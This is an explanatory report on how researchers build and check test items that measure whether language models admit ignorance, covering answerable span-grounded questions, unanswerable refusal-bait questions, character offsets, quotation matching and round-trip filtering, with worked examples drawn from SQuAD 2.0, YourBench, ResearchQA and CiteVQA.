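# Span-Grounded Questions and Refusal-Bait Questions: Testing Whether Language Models Admit Ignorance

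## What are span-grounded questions and refusal-bait questions?

Researchers use span-grounded questions and refusal-bait questions together to test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, admit when they don't know something. A span-grounded question comes with a source text and a record of the exact words in that text that are supposed to answer it. A refusal-bait question looks similar and invites an equally specific answer, but the evidence doesn't support one, so the model should say "I don't know" or correct the question's false assumption.

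A test needs both kinds of question, because a model that answers everything can score very well when every question has an answer, and a model that always replies "I don't know" gets a perfect score on refusal-bait questions. hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model’s ability to express uncertainty* (2025) recommends that engineers use a roughly equal mix, but notes that the diversity and difficulty of the questions matter more than the ratio.

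The term "refusal-bait" is rare in the literature. Most papers call these questions "unanswerable", "adversarial" or "should-abstain", and *ELOQ* (2024), which studies systems that look up a document before they answer, calls them "out-of-scope".

### An invented example

An invented one-sentence source reads, "The trial enrolled 212 patients in Oslo between 2019 and 2021." The answer to "How many patients were enrolled?" is "212". The source doesn't answer "How many patients withdrew?", even though it contains a number of patients. The two questions form a matched pair, meaning an answerable and an unanswerable question that differ only in the detail that removes the answer (here, the verb).

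Each test item consists of a question, its source, its label and its grading rule. The model is told to answer both kinds of question from the source alone.

| Field | Span-grounded item | Refusal-bait item |
|---|---|---|
| Source version | Trial note, version 1 | Trial note, version 1 |
| Source text | The trial enrolled 212 patients in Oslo between 2019 and 2021. | The trial enrolled 212 patients in Oslo between 2019 and 2021. |
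| Question | How many patients were enrolled? | How many patients withdrew? |
| Answer | 212 | None |
| Offsets | Start 19, end 22 | None |
| Label | Answerable | Unanswerable |
| Grading rule | Correct if the reply gives 212, in any wording. Any other number is wrong. "I don't know" is an unnecessary abstention. | Correct if the reply declines to give a number because the source has none. Any definite number is a false answer, including 212 and 0. |

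The characters "212" are the span, a continuous stretch of the source that supports the answer, and 19 and 22 are its offsets. Counting starts from 0 just before the "T" of "The". The span includes the character at the start position and excludes the one at the end position, so its length is 22 − 19 = 3. The W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, uses the same convention for web page annotations and warns that such positions are "very brittle" when the text changes. If an editor inserts the word "randomised" before "trial", offsets 19 to 22 select "l e" instead of "212", which is why there is a field for the source version.

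Real records often have fewer fields. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SQuAD 2.0*, which documents a well-known reading test from 2018, shows an entry with a passage, the question "When were the Normans in Normandy?" and four reference answers. Three of the answers are "10th and 11th centuries", starting at position 94, and one is "in the 10th and 11th centuries", starting at 87. The entry omits the end position because software can calculate it by adding the answer's length to its start. It also has no label for whether the question is answerable, since unanswerable questions are marked by an empty list of answers.

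### Three meanings of "unanswerable"

People call a question unanswerable when the given text doesn't contain the answer, when a particular model doesn't know it, or when nobody does. A question can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting all three.

The source sentence doesn't give the number of withdrawals, regardless of what anyone knows about the trial. If the trial's organisers published a paper reporting 17 withdrawals, a model trained on that paper may be able to answer the question, while an older model can't. If the organisers never tracked withdrawals and nobody can reconstruct the figure, no document or model can supply it. The sentence does answer "How many patients were enrolled?", but a model may be unable to answer that question without seeing the sentence.

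The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) gives formal definitions of the two kinds of ignorance that don't depend on a supplied text. Let Q_k be the set of all question-and-answer pairs (q, a) that express some piece of knowledge k, in every possible wording. The piece is "model-specific unknown" if humans know it but, for every pair in Q_k,

P_θ(a | q) < ε

where θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and ε is a chosen threshold. In words, the model gives the right answer too little probability however one asks. The piece is "model-agnostic unknown" if Q_k is empty, since nobody has a correct answer to put into a pair.

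The "for every pair" requirement makes it hard to establish that a particular model doesn't know a fact. A model can fail on one wording and succeed on another, which the survey treats as a separate category, and no tester can try all wordings. So the label "this model doesn't know" is an estimate from a handful of attempts, and it may not hold for the next model. Still, these labels often carry over. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) examined facts that training data rarely mention and found that each model did not know 67–93% of its question bank in each language. Models from different families largely lacked the same facts, with a Jaccard similarity (the number of facts both models lack, divided by the number at least one lacks) of 0.75 to 0.91. When the researchers used one model's unknown facts to predict another's, 76–99% of the predictions were right. At the low end,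 about a quarter of the borrowed labels would be wrong, which is a high error rate for a test.

A question may be unanswerable because its text leaves something out or because of a gap in human knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing when models decline to answer, distinguishes the two by whether more context would help. In its example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. The question can be answered once the weight is added. More context would not help with a question that has no documented, agreed answer.

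Whether a question is answerable therefore depends on the stated evidence. It is answerable if that evidence supports one correct answer, so changing either the question or the evidence can change the label.

### Open-book and closed-book tests

In an open-book test, the model receives the source along with the question, while in a closed-book test it has only the knowledge stored in its parameters during training. The exam analogy goes back at least to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which tested how well models answer questions without access to outside text.

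The trial example is open-book and wouldn't work without its source. "How many patients were enrolled?" doesn't identify a trial, so the sensible reply would be to ask which one. A closed-book version would have to name the trial, and the tester would then need another basis for the label, such as evidence that no such trial exists.

*NanoKnow* (2026) tested several sizes of nanochat, a family of small language models, on the same questions with and without a passage containing the answer. All of them were much more accurate with the passage. The larger models were more accurate without it and, on average, gained relatively less from it. A wrong answer in a closed-book test may therefore mean that the model never learned the fact, whereas a wrong answer in an open-book test that supplies the answer means that the model failed to find or use it.

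A model's memory can still affect its answers on an open-book test. If the organisers did publish the figure of 17 withdrawals, a model might recall it and reply "17", which is true but unsupported by the source. If the item tells the model to use only the source, that reply is a false answer. Without that instruction, marking the model down would be harsh, and the label is arguably at fault. Including the instruction in the item removes this ambiguity.

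### Abstention and policy refusal

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because knowledge or evidence is lacking. A policy refusal, in which a model declines because it treats the request as unsafe or forbidden, doesn't count as abstention here. Kirichenko and colleagues also exclude refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. Their definition of abstention is otherwise fairly broad and includes expressions of uncertainty, caveats, and replies that answer one part of a question while pointing out that another part has no answer.

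Researchers use "abstention" and "refusal" inconsistently. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals made for safety. *RefusalBench*, by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, uses "selective refusal" for declining to answer because the supplied context is flawed, which counts as abstention in this report. The title of *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) probably gives the clearest names for the distinction. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) further separates refusals that cite a system's policy from those that cite ethics.

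Refusals due to ignorance and refusals for safety look alike, which makes them hard for a tester to tell apart. To study this, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One template asks how to find somebody's phone number. One version uses a fictional person, so the model can't have the answer, and another uses a real and sensitive target, so the model shouldn't help. The other two prompts use targets for which a normal answer is fine. The researchers then compared the internal activity of six models on the refused prompts and on their harmless counterparts.

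For both kinds of refusal, the shift in activity from harmless to refused prompts pointed in similar directions. At the layer where they agreed most, the cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical directions. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected by chance. So the mechanisms overlap but are not the same. Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so their data can't be used to estimate how often a model gives the wrong kind of refusal in ordinary use.

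A crude grader that searches replies for "I can't help with that" will count policy refusals as admissions of ignorance. Some questions make poor bait because even a careful reader can't tell the two apart. For example, the trial note doesn't answer "What is the first patient's home address?", but a model might also decline the question on privacy grounds, so the reply "I can't provide that" doesn't show why the model declined.

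### SQuAD and SQuAD 2.0

The practice of storing answers as spans owes much to *SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. The instructions encouraged them to phrase the questions in their own words, and the interface disabled copying and pasting. Spans were attractive partly because they are easier to grade than free-form answers.

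Every question in that dataset was supposed to have an answer in its paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, pointed out that a system could therefore do well by picking whichever span seemed most related to the question, without checking that the text supported it. They released SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs. Crowdworkers had to write questions that referred to things in the paragraph but couldn't be answered from it, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The bait question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph never names the treaty, but a careless reader might answer with the Act, much as they might answer "212" from the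 trial note.

Unanswerable questions make up a third of the training set (43,498 of 130,319) and about half of the test set (4,332 of 8,862). The main score, F1, gives partial credit for words that an answer shares with the reference answer. A model gets full marks on an unanswerable question if it abstains and zero otherwise.

| F1 on the test set | SQuAD 1.1 (all answerable) | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
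| Best system tested in 2018 | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| Humans | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| Always abstaining | – | 48.9 |

The best system's score fell by almost 20 points to 66.3, while the human score barely changed. That put the system closer to a program that always abstains than to people. The system had trained on SQuAD 2.0's own unanswerable questions, and the researchers had tuned its threshold for abstaining, so unfamiliarity can't explain the fall. The planted answers worked as intended. For both systems and humans, roughly half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions matched them exactly. Human-written bait was also much harder than the automatic kinds available then. The same system scored 67.6 on the development set, but 83.0 and 89.6 when two automatic methods generated the unanswerable questions. The dataset has some noise, since 7% of the "unanswerable" questions in a sample had an answer.

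Systems closed the gap less than a year after the paper. On Stanford's leaderboard for the dataset, a system first passed the human F1 score of 89.452 on 20 March 2019, and the top entry reached 93.214 in June 2021. These results show that systems can learn the task from tens of thousands of training examples in the same style. They show less clearly that systems check their evidence in general, because the systems could instead have learned what crowdworkers' trick questions tend to look like.

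Later datasets went well beyond single paragraphs, and Wen and colleagues survey many of them. Some make questions unanswerable by removing evidence. MuSiQue, for instance, has questions that require several paragraphs, and its creators removed the supporting ones. Others test the limits of a model's memory. PUQA has questions about scientific papers published in 2023, after the tested models' training data ended. A third group in the survey concerns human values, which mostly means policy refusal. SQuAD 2.0 has stayed in use, and Kirichenko and colleagues included it among their 20 datasets in 2025.

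## How is a generated question tied to an exact place in its source?

When SQuAD's crowdworkers highlighted an answer, the software recorded its position in the source. A language model that writes questions produces only text, which then has to be connected to a position in the source. Pipelines, meaning programs that chain such steps together, work in one of two orders. Span-first pipelines choose a span and have a model write a question for it. Question-first pipelines have a model write a question and an answer, then ask it for a quotation that supports them.

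### The two orders of work

*Covering Uncommon Ground* (2023), a Google Research paper on follow-up questions for students, uses a simple span-first pipeline. A parser (a program that breaks sentences into grammatical phrases) extracts phrases from the source, leaving out whole sentences and lone function words such as prepositions. For each phrase, a second model then writes questions that the phrase should answer. In the trial note, the parser might pick "212 patients", and the program would have its offsets, 19 and 31, before any question was written.

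This guarantees that the span is in the source and that its position is right, but not that the question fits. From a sentence about a footballer in a purple jersey, the Google system generated the question "What is the man in the cartoon wearing?", although the source mentions no cartoon. The next section covers how to check that a span answers its question.

The question-first order lets a model read a whole document and write questions a reader might have, including ones that no single phrase answers. But it guarantees less, because nothing connects the item to the source until a program finds the quotation there, and that check shows only that the words exist. Another weakness is that the model chooses an answer before looking for support.

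Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, where they trained small models to find the sentences that support an answer. For their span-first data, SynQA, a program selected sentences from Wikipedia, and the model Llama 70B wrote questions and answers that those sentences fully supported. For the comparison data, Syn-Att, several models received existing questions and answers and voted on which sentences supported them. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on each set and gave both the same tests. F1 combines precision, the share of chosen sentences that are right, with recall, the share of right sentences that were chosen.

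| F1 on finding the supporting sentences | Trained on SynQA (evidence first) | Trained on Syn-Att (evidence last) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 96.1 | 93.0 |
| HotpotQA (needs several sentences) | 78.2 | 56.1 |
| QuAC (from conversations) | 91.1 | 75.9 |
| CoQA (from conversations) | 74.8 | 62.6 |

The Syn-Att column gives the better of two training runs. Most of the gap is in precision. On QuAC, 93.3% of the sentences the SynQA model chose were right, against 64.9% for the other model, while recall was about the same. This suggests that models mark too much text when they look for support after the fact. However, besides the order of work, the two sets also differed in their questions and in the models that produced the data. I expect part of the gap would close if a stronger model chose the supporting sentences.

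### Why code does the counting

Asking the model for start and end positions instead of a quotation works badly. Language models read text as tokens, chunks that often cover several characters, and they learn only indirectly how many characters each token contains. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, call the positions that models give "informed guesses". In their test of marking people, organisations and places in a text, Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 of 27.7 when it gave character positions and 81.7 when it quoted the names and code located them. Inserting a position number before every word of the input raised the F1 for positions to 70.0, still lower than with quoting.

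In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse operation by giving models a document of 200–500 words and a pair of offsets, and asking for the text in between. With four worked examples, the best of eight open-weight models returned exactly the right text 6.75% of the time, and the others managed 0.5% or less. These models had 2 to 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may well do better. Those models can also write code to do the counting, which Larni and colleagues recommend for this kind of task. A model can number the characters in its reasoning, as Semin and colleagues saw a smaller one do, but this takes far more output, and some runs hit the length limit before giving an answer.

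Quoting has a different problem. Models correct typos, change capitals and close up odd spacing in the text they copy. In one of Semin and colleagues' examples, the source has "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, but the model returned "Saint-Gaudens", so an exact text search of the source won't find it.

One remedy is a more tolerant search. *NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025), a study of historical texts, allowed one error for every five characters of the quotation, and its search then located every span. Semin and colleagues' own method, LogitMatch, prevents copying errors instead. The model can start a quotation anywhere in the source, but the program then blocks every token that doesn't either continue the source text from that point or close the quotation.

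LogitMatch guarantees that a quotation is verbatim, but not that it is well chosen. It raised a 24-billion-parameter model's F1 at marking grammatical errors from 15.5 to 23.0, but Llama-3.3-70B's score on names fell slightly, from 81.7 to 79.8. It has to adjust how the model chooses each token, so it suits models that testers run on their own machines.

### From a quotation to offsets

Suppose the trial note comes from a PDF, and the extraction software left a word broken across two lines. The saved text reads "The trial en-", then a line break, then "rolled 212 patients in Oslo between 2019 and 2021." A model answers "212" and supports it with the tidied quotation "The trial enrolled 212 patients". Code can find the offsets in five steps.

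1. Fix the source version. The pipeline saves the extracted text along with a hash, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if the text does. It also has to settle what counts as one character, because Python counts a simple emoji as one and JavaScript counts it as two.
2. Normalise the text. The program makes a working copy of the source, in which it rejoins broken words, straightens curly quotation marks and splits ligatures (single characters such as "ﬁ") into separate letters. It treats the quotation the same way. For each character in the working copy, it records which character of the saved text it came from.
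3. Search for the quotation. In the working copy, the quotation runs from 0 to 31, and the answer "212" lies inside it, from 19 to 22.
4. Map the match back. The hyphen and the line break take up two extra positions in the saved text, so the first "2" is at position 21 there and the last is at 23, which makes the stored offsets 21 and 24. The program should map the last character and then add one. If it maps the end offset directly, the span can pick up deleted characters that come after it.
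5. Resolve repeated matches. If the quotation or the answer occurs more than once, the program has to work out which occurrence the model meant.

A quick final test is to extract the saved text between the stored offsets and compare it with the answer. This catches most mapping errors, but not offsets that point to the same words elsewhere in the text.

Repeated matches are easy to mishandle because most search functions return the first match without warning that there are others. If the note began with "All 212 patients gave consent", a search for "212" would return valid-looking offsets in that sentence, which doesn't give the enrolment figure. Searching for the answer only inside the longer quotation usually fixes this. If the quotation itself repeats, the pipeline can request a longer one or discard the item. The W3C's annotation standard also lets software store the words just before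 and after a quotation, which helps tell identical passages apart.

Another option is to ask the model which occurrence it means. Semin and colleagues tested this on sequences of about 100 random words, where models had to find a pattern only where a certain word was or wasn't next to it. Adding an occurrence number raised Llama-3.3-70B's F1 from 48.5 to 86.5 on this task, but made no clear difference for names or translation errors, where repeats are rarer. This method requires the model to count again, but only to two or three in most documents.

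### YourBench's citation check

YourBench, an open-source program released in 2025, generates test questions from whatever documents a user supplies. A model writes each question with an answer and one or more supporting quotations, which YourBench calls citations. Code then scores each citation by its partial ratio, a measure of how closely it matches the most similar stretch of the document:

PR(c, d) = max over s of 2 × M(c, s) / (|c| + |s|)

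Here c is the citation, d is the document and s is a stretch of d. M(c, s) is the number of characters that match in the same order, and |c| and |s| are the lengths of the two strings. An exact quotation scores 1. For a question with N citations, YourBench takes the average:

G = (PR(c₁, d) + … + PR(c_N, d)) / N

It keeps the question only if G is at least 0.85. This threshold allows for small copying errors and extraction noise, but it can also let changed facts through.

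The full sentence in the original trial note has 62 characters. If a model quotes it with "272" instead of "212", 61 characters still match, and the score is 2 × 61 / (62 + 62) = 0.98. The table shows this and some other altered citations, each as the only citation for its question. The last column applies a further rule that every number and name in the citation must appear, in the same order, in the matching stretch of the source.

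| Citation | Partial ratio | Passes at 0.85? | Numbers and names match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| The sentence with "272" for "212" | 0.98 | Yes | No |
| The sentence with "985" for "212" and "Rome" for "Oslo" | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| "272 patients" | 0.92 | Yes | No |
| "272" | 0.67 | No | No |

The threshold allows one wrong character in any citation of seven characters or more, and up to nine in the full sentence. *NER4all or Context is All You Need* uses a looser one-in-five rule, which would allow twelve. Both rules are strict only with very short strings, so it makes sense to allow small errors when searching for the quotation but require an exact match for the answer inside it. If the model's answer is also "272", the exact search fails and the pipeline can drop the item.

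Averaging the scores also lets a question pass with a poorly matched citation. If two citations are exact and score 1 each, a third can score as little as 0.55 and the question still passes. Requiring every citation to reach the threshold would prevent this.

Exact matching of numbers and names would catch the errors that matter most for short factual answers, but it has two drawbacks. Scanning software sometimes misreads "212" as "2l2", with a lowercase L in the middle, and exact matching would then reject a correct citation. Exact matching also misses changes to ordinary words. If a source contains the sentence "The drug was not effective in older patients", a citation that drops the "not" still scores at least 0.9 and contains no wrong number or name.

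### ResearchQA's quotations and matcher

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) uses a much stricter matcher. Its dataset has 6,211 questions on 494 open-access scientific papers in eight fields, from mathematics to public health. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, expected answers and supporting quotations by filling in a schema (a form with fixed fields). For each paper, the schema requires three to five excerpts with a lookup question and a comprehension question on each, two or three multi-hop questions (which need facts from different parts of the paper), and two or three adversarial (refusal-bait) questions.

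| Question type | Supporting evidence | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | One section | None |
| Comprehension | One or two sections | Grading criteria |
| Multi-hop | Two or more sections | How the facts combine; grading criteria |
| Adversarial | Usually none, or one section that refutes the premise | What is wrong with the question; whether to decline; grading criteria |

For each section of evidence, the model normally supplies two or three alternative quotations of 50–200 words, each of which should support the answer by itself. The model is instructed to copy quotations character for character and to give only one if there is no valid second one. In the form, each excerpt comes before its lookup and comprehension questions and the quotations come after them, so the order of work combines the two described above.

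A schema can force a model to supply quotations, but a separate matcher has to check that they appear in the paper. The dataset stores quotations and section names but no offsets, so a program has to search the text whenever it needs a position. Text extracted from a PDF often has words hyphenated at line ends, stray spaces inside words, ligatures and curly quotation marks. The matcher normalises both the quotation and the paper, then looks for an exact match. If that fails, it removes all spaces from both and tries again. This lets "pa tients" match "patients", with a small risk that "no table" will also match "notable". Such a coincidence is unlikely to matter in a quotation of 50 words or more.

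Imran and Solanky considered matching by embedding similarity instead, but rejected it because an invented quotation on the right topic would pass. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts on the same subject tend to have similar embeddings. If a quotation changed "212 patients in Oslo" to "272 patients in Oslo", its embedding would still be very close to the original's, but ResearchQA's matcher would reject it for the wrong digit. The matcher also rejects faithful paraphrases, which Imran and Solanky accept because they instruct the tested models to quote verbatim.

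The matcher serves to check the tested models' quotations as well as the dataset's own. To decide whether a model has cited enough, ResearchQA requires at least one listed quotation from every required section, and any of the alternatives within a section will do. The result is a fraction:

section coverage = required sections cited / required sections

Suppose a trial paper states in two passages of its Methods section that 212 patients enrolled, and in one passage of its Results that 17 withdrew. The question "What share of patients withdrew?" needs both numbers, and the answer is 17/212, or about 8%. A model gets full coverage if it cites the Results passage and either Methods passage. If it cites only the two Methods passages, it gets 0.5, even though those are two of the three listed quotations.

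An earlier version of the dataset kept all the quotations in one flat list, which made these cases indistinguishable. Imran and Solanky also decided not to limit each question to one correct quotation, because models often cited other passages that were just as good. Their first attempts at generation produced too few alternatives, so they added a step to find more. A model can still lose credit for citing a valid passage that nobody listed.

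The main weakness is that no human experts have systematically validated the questions, answers or quotations. The developers checked individual rows, but otherwise relied on the matcher and a model judge to reveal mistakes during testing. An exact match rules out an invented quotation, but a real quotation could still be attached to the wrong question.

### Answers spread over several spans

A list of offsets is ambiguous unless the item also records how the spans relate. The spans may be alternatives, as with the two Methods passages, or separate facts that a reader has to combine, like the enrolment and withdrawal figures. If the question asks for a list, the spans may be the answer.

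For questions that require combining facts, Radevski and colleagues follow links between Wikipedia articles to collect a chain of sentences. They give the model only this chain and prompt it to write a question that needs all of it. The finished item also includes up to three similar articles as distractors for each source article, to make the evidence harder to find.

When a question has a list of answers, the answer spans must belong together. *REGULAR* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that extracted every name from a passage about a soap opera. The names mixed characters with actors, and the only question that fitted them all was "Who are the people in this passage?" The *REGULAR* system instead starts by having a model turn the passage into a graph of relations. If the passage describes John's hobbies, the graph links "John" to "basketball" and to "baseball" by the relation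 "like". The program then selects as answers two or more things that have the same relation to the same entity. A second model writes several candidate questions, and a third tries to answer each one from the passage. The system keeps the question whose answers best match the chosen spans, in this case "What sports does John like?"

Lin and colleagues trained models on 5,000 of these questions and tested them on three human-annotated datasets. Llama3.1-8B reached an average exact-match F1 of 74.5, compared with 71.3 when trained on questions and answers that GPT-4o had written together, and 69.5 when trained on data from LIQUID, an older system that also picks its answers first but doesn't check how they are related. So choosing spans first wasn't enough to beat GPT-4o, and which spans were chosen seems to have mattered more than the order. REGULAR had an advantage because two of its component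 models had trained on data from two of the three test datasets, but it also scored highest on the third.

### Page regions in place of character offsets

Character offsets don't work well for scanned pages, tables and charts. A scan has no characters until software recognises them, and extracting a table as plain text can scramble its rows. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead links each piece of evidence to a region of the page, using a document number, a page number and the coordinates of two opposite corners of a box. The benchmark has 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs, which average 40.6 pages.

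A parser draws the boxes around complete elements, such as a paragraph, a table or a figure. People tend to disagree about how much a box should include. In ViDoRe V3, an earlier dataset with hand-drawn boxes, the annotators' boxes had an average overlap of only 0.50, where 1 means identical. The parser gives nearly the same boundaries each time it reads a document, although it presumably repeats its mistakes too. Boxes are coarser than offsets, because a box around a paragraph doesn't show which three characters contain the answer.

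CiteVQA's pipeline collects evidence before it writes the question. A model searches the parsed elements, sometimes across several documents, and groups related facts into a package. The pipeline then chooses a question template based on real questions from the same field and fills it in from the evidence. For questions that span documents, it joins pages from different files into a temporary document and records which original page each box came from.

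The average question has 2.57 evidence elements, and some of them may be unnecessary. To find which ones matter, the pipeline hides one element at a time and asks a model to answer the question. If the model fails without an element, the pipeline labels that element crucial. It discards questions with no crucial element. This probably removes some good questions, because when two elements each contain the full answer, hiding either one makes no difference. ResearchQA would list two such elements as alternatives. Nearly 30% of the crucial elements are tables, images or equations, which a text-only pipeline could easily miss or garble. Experts who reviewed 200 items rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average.

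A model's box rarely has exactly the same edges as the stored one, so CiteVQA measures their overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 0.5 or more counts as a match. A box the same size as the stored one but shifted right by a quarter of its width has an IoU of 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 and passes, while a shift of half its width lowers the IoU to 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, which is below the threshold.

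Imprecise box boundaries accounted for only 1–5% of models' failures on CiteVQA's combined test of answer and evidence, while citations of the wrong page or element accounted for 35–52%. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers but only 59.0 when it also had to cite suitable evidence.

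## How can one check that the span answers the question?

Offsets show where a span is, and quote matching shows that its words appear in the source, but neither shows that those words answer the question. Suppose a model reads the trial note and writes "How many patients completed the trial?" with the answer "212". The offsets 19 and 22 are right, and the supporting quotation "The trial enrolled 212 patients" is exact. The item is still wrong, because the sentence gives the number of patients who enrolled. If the item enters a test as an answerable question, a careful model will lose a mark for replying "I don't know", while a careless one will gain a mark for answering "212".

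### Four conditions for an answerable item

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), from University College London and Facebook AI Research, describes a pipeline that writes difficult questions for training reading models. Its researchers counted a generated question as valid if it met four conditions:

1. A single continuous span in the passage answers it.
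2. It has only one valid answer, or one that is clearly the best. If a passage refers to somebody by name and by pronoun, for example, the name is the answer.
3. A person with enough time could answer it correctly.
4. The correct answer is the one from which the model generated the question.

The question about completing the trial fails the first condition. "In which year did the trial run?" fails the second, since 2019, 2020 and 2021 are all defensible answers. If a model starts from the span "212" but writes "Where did the trial take place?", the question has a good answer and fails only the fourth condition, so replacing the stored answer with "Oslo" fixes it.

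The first condition is too narrow for some of the items in the previous section. For example, the share of patients who withdrew depends on two numbers in different places, so no single span can supply it. A sensible condition for such items is that the listed spans together are enough to answer the question.

The researchers trained their question generator on six different sets of human-written questions and read 30 generated questions from each version. Between 70% and 93% were valid. The most common fault was a mismatch with the intended answer, which was the only fault in four of the six samples. One passage lists actors who played the Master, a villain in *Doctor Who*, including Derek Jacobi and John Simm. Given the answer "Derek Jacobi", one version produced "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?" Simm played the Master, not the Doctor, so the generator had accidentally produced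 a refusal-bait question. Mismatches were common in its attempts at complex questions, though these still read well. With samples of 30, one question changes the result by 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between the versions mean little.

### Round-trip checking

The usual automatic check is to have a model answer the question and see whether it arrives at the stored answer. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, gave the method its name. For a source c, it works as follows:

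1. A model or parser selects an answer a in c, such as "212".
2. A generator writes a question q from a and c.
3. A checker receives q and c, but not a, and gives its own answer a*.
4. The program keeps the item if a* matches a.

The checker must be able to abstain. Asked "How many patients completed the trial?", a careful checker replies that the source doesn't give this number, and the program drops the item. A checker that has to answer will probably choose "212", the only patient count in the sentence, and the item passes.

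Step 4 also needs a rule for what counts as a match. An exact comparison rejects "212 patients" when the stored answer is "212". F1, which measures word overlap, is more lenient, but it can score a wrong answer higher than a right one. "212" and "212 patients" have an F1 of 0.67, while "212 patients in Oslo" and "272 patients in Oslo" have 0.75, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject the right answer and accept the wrong one. As with quotations, requiring numbers and names to match exactly is safer.

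The method spread quickly because it needs no human labour. *PAQ* (2021) used it to build a collection of 65 million questions from Wikipedia, and according to *QA Is the New KR* (2022), the filter discarded more than three quarters of the questions generated. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 wrote each question and answer, then answered the question again without seeing its first answer. In *Ask To The Point*, Liu, Huang and Chang (2023) made the check part of training. Their question generator learns jointly with a module that must find the answer from the text and the question.

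A recent version also tests whether a search can find the evidence. *S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) generated questions for training models to search through documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question twice, first from the documents behind it and then from 40 documents returned by a keyword search. The program kept the question if the two answers overlapped enough. A model trained on questions that skipped this check did worse. This version has no separate stored answer, so agreement shows that Gemini's answer is stable across the two sets of documents. Gemini could still misread the same passage both times and give the same wrong answer.

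### What filtering gains and loses

*Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (Puri, Spring and colleagues, 2020) measured the filter's effect by training reading models on generated questions and testing them on SQuAD's human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model's answer exactly matched a reference answer.

| Training questions | Number | 345-million-parameter reader | BERT-Large reader |
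|---|---|---|---|
| Answers chosen by a model, no filter | 229,297 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| The same, with round-trip filter | 93,866 | 86.3 | 84.1 |
| The same, with two questions per answer and the filter | 184,992 | 87.1 | 85.2 |
| Answers chosen by people, no filter | 42,472 | 83.4 | 79.0 |
| The same, with round-trip filter | 24,310 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| The same, with two questions per answer and the filter | 47,772 | 85.6 | 81.7 |

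The filter removed 59% of the questions when a model had chosen the answers, and it raised the larger reader's score by 7.2 points, matching its score with human-written questions. When people had chosen the answers, the filter still removed 43% of the questions, and BERT-Large did worse. Puri and colleagues concluded that the filter was discarding questions about good answers. Writing two questions for each answer and checking them separately more than made up for the loss.

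These scores are only indirect evidence about test items, because different faults matter in training and testing. A model can learn from a large set with some wrong labels, but in a test each wrong label distorts the score. Test builders can also discard half of the candidate items, as long as they don't discard mainly the hard ones.

Keeping only the questions that models answer as intended probably removes some valid hard questions. A 2021 study of adversarial questions used six checkers, which were copies of the same kind of model trained with different random seeds. Keeping a question only if all six gave the intended answer left 250,188 of 566,730 questions. The researchers then tried relabelling. They kept a question unchanged if at least five checkers gave the intended answer, replaced the answer if at least two agreed on another one, and discarded the rest, which left 528,694 questions.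 Compared with the strict filter, relabelling raised a reader model's F1 from 86.2 to 87.0 on ordinary SQuAD questions and from 40.3 to 44.6 on the hardest set of adversarial questions. The larger gain on hard questions is what one would expect if the strict filter had removed valid ones. Relabelling is still a poor choice for a test, since agreement between two of six near-identical models is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

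The opposite error is keeping a bad item because the generator and the checker made the same mistake. If both confuse enrolling in a trial with completing it, they agree on "212". This is most likely when a model checks its own questions, and using six copies that differ only in their random seeds helps little. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends using a different and preferably stronger model as the checker.

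Some evidence suggests that agreement is reliable when the two sides are independent. In a later part of the 2021 study, crowdworkers asked questions and trained models answered them. The researchers examined 50 questions that a model had answered correctly and found all 50 valid. This result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Because people wrote the questions, it also provides little evidence about agreement between two language models with similar training.

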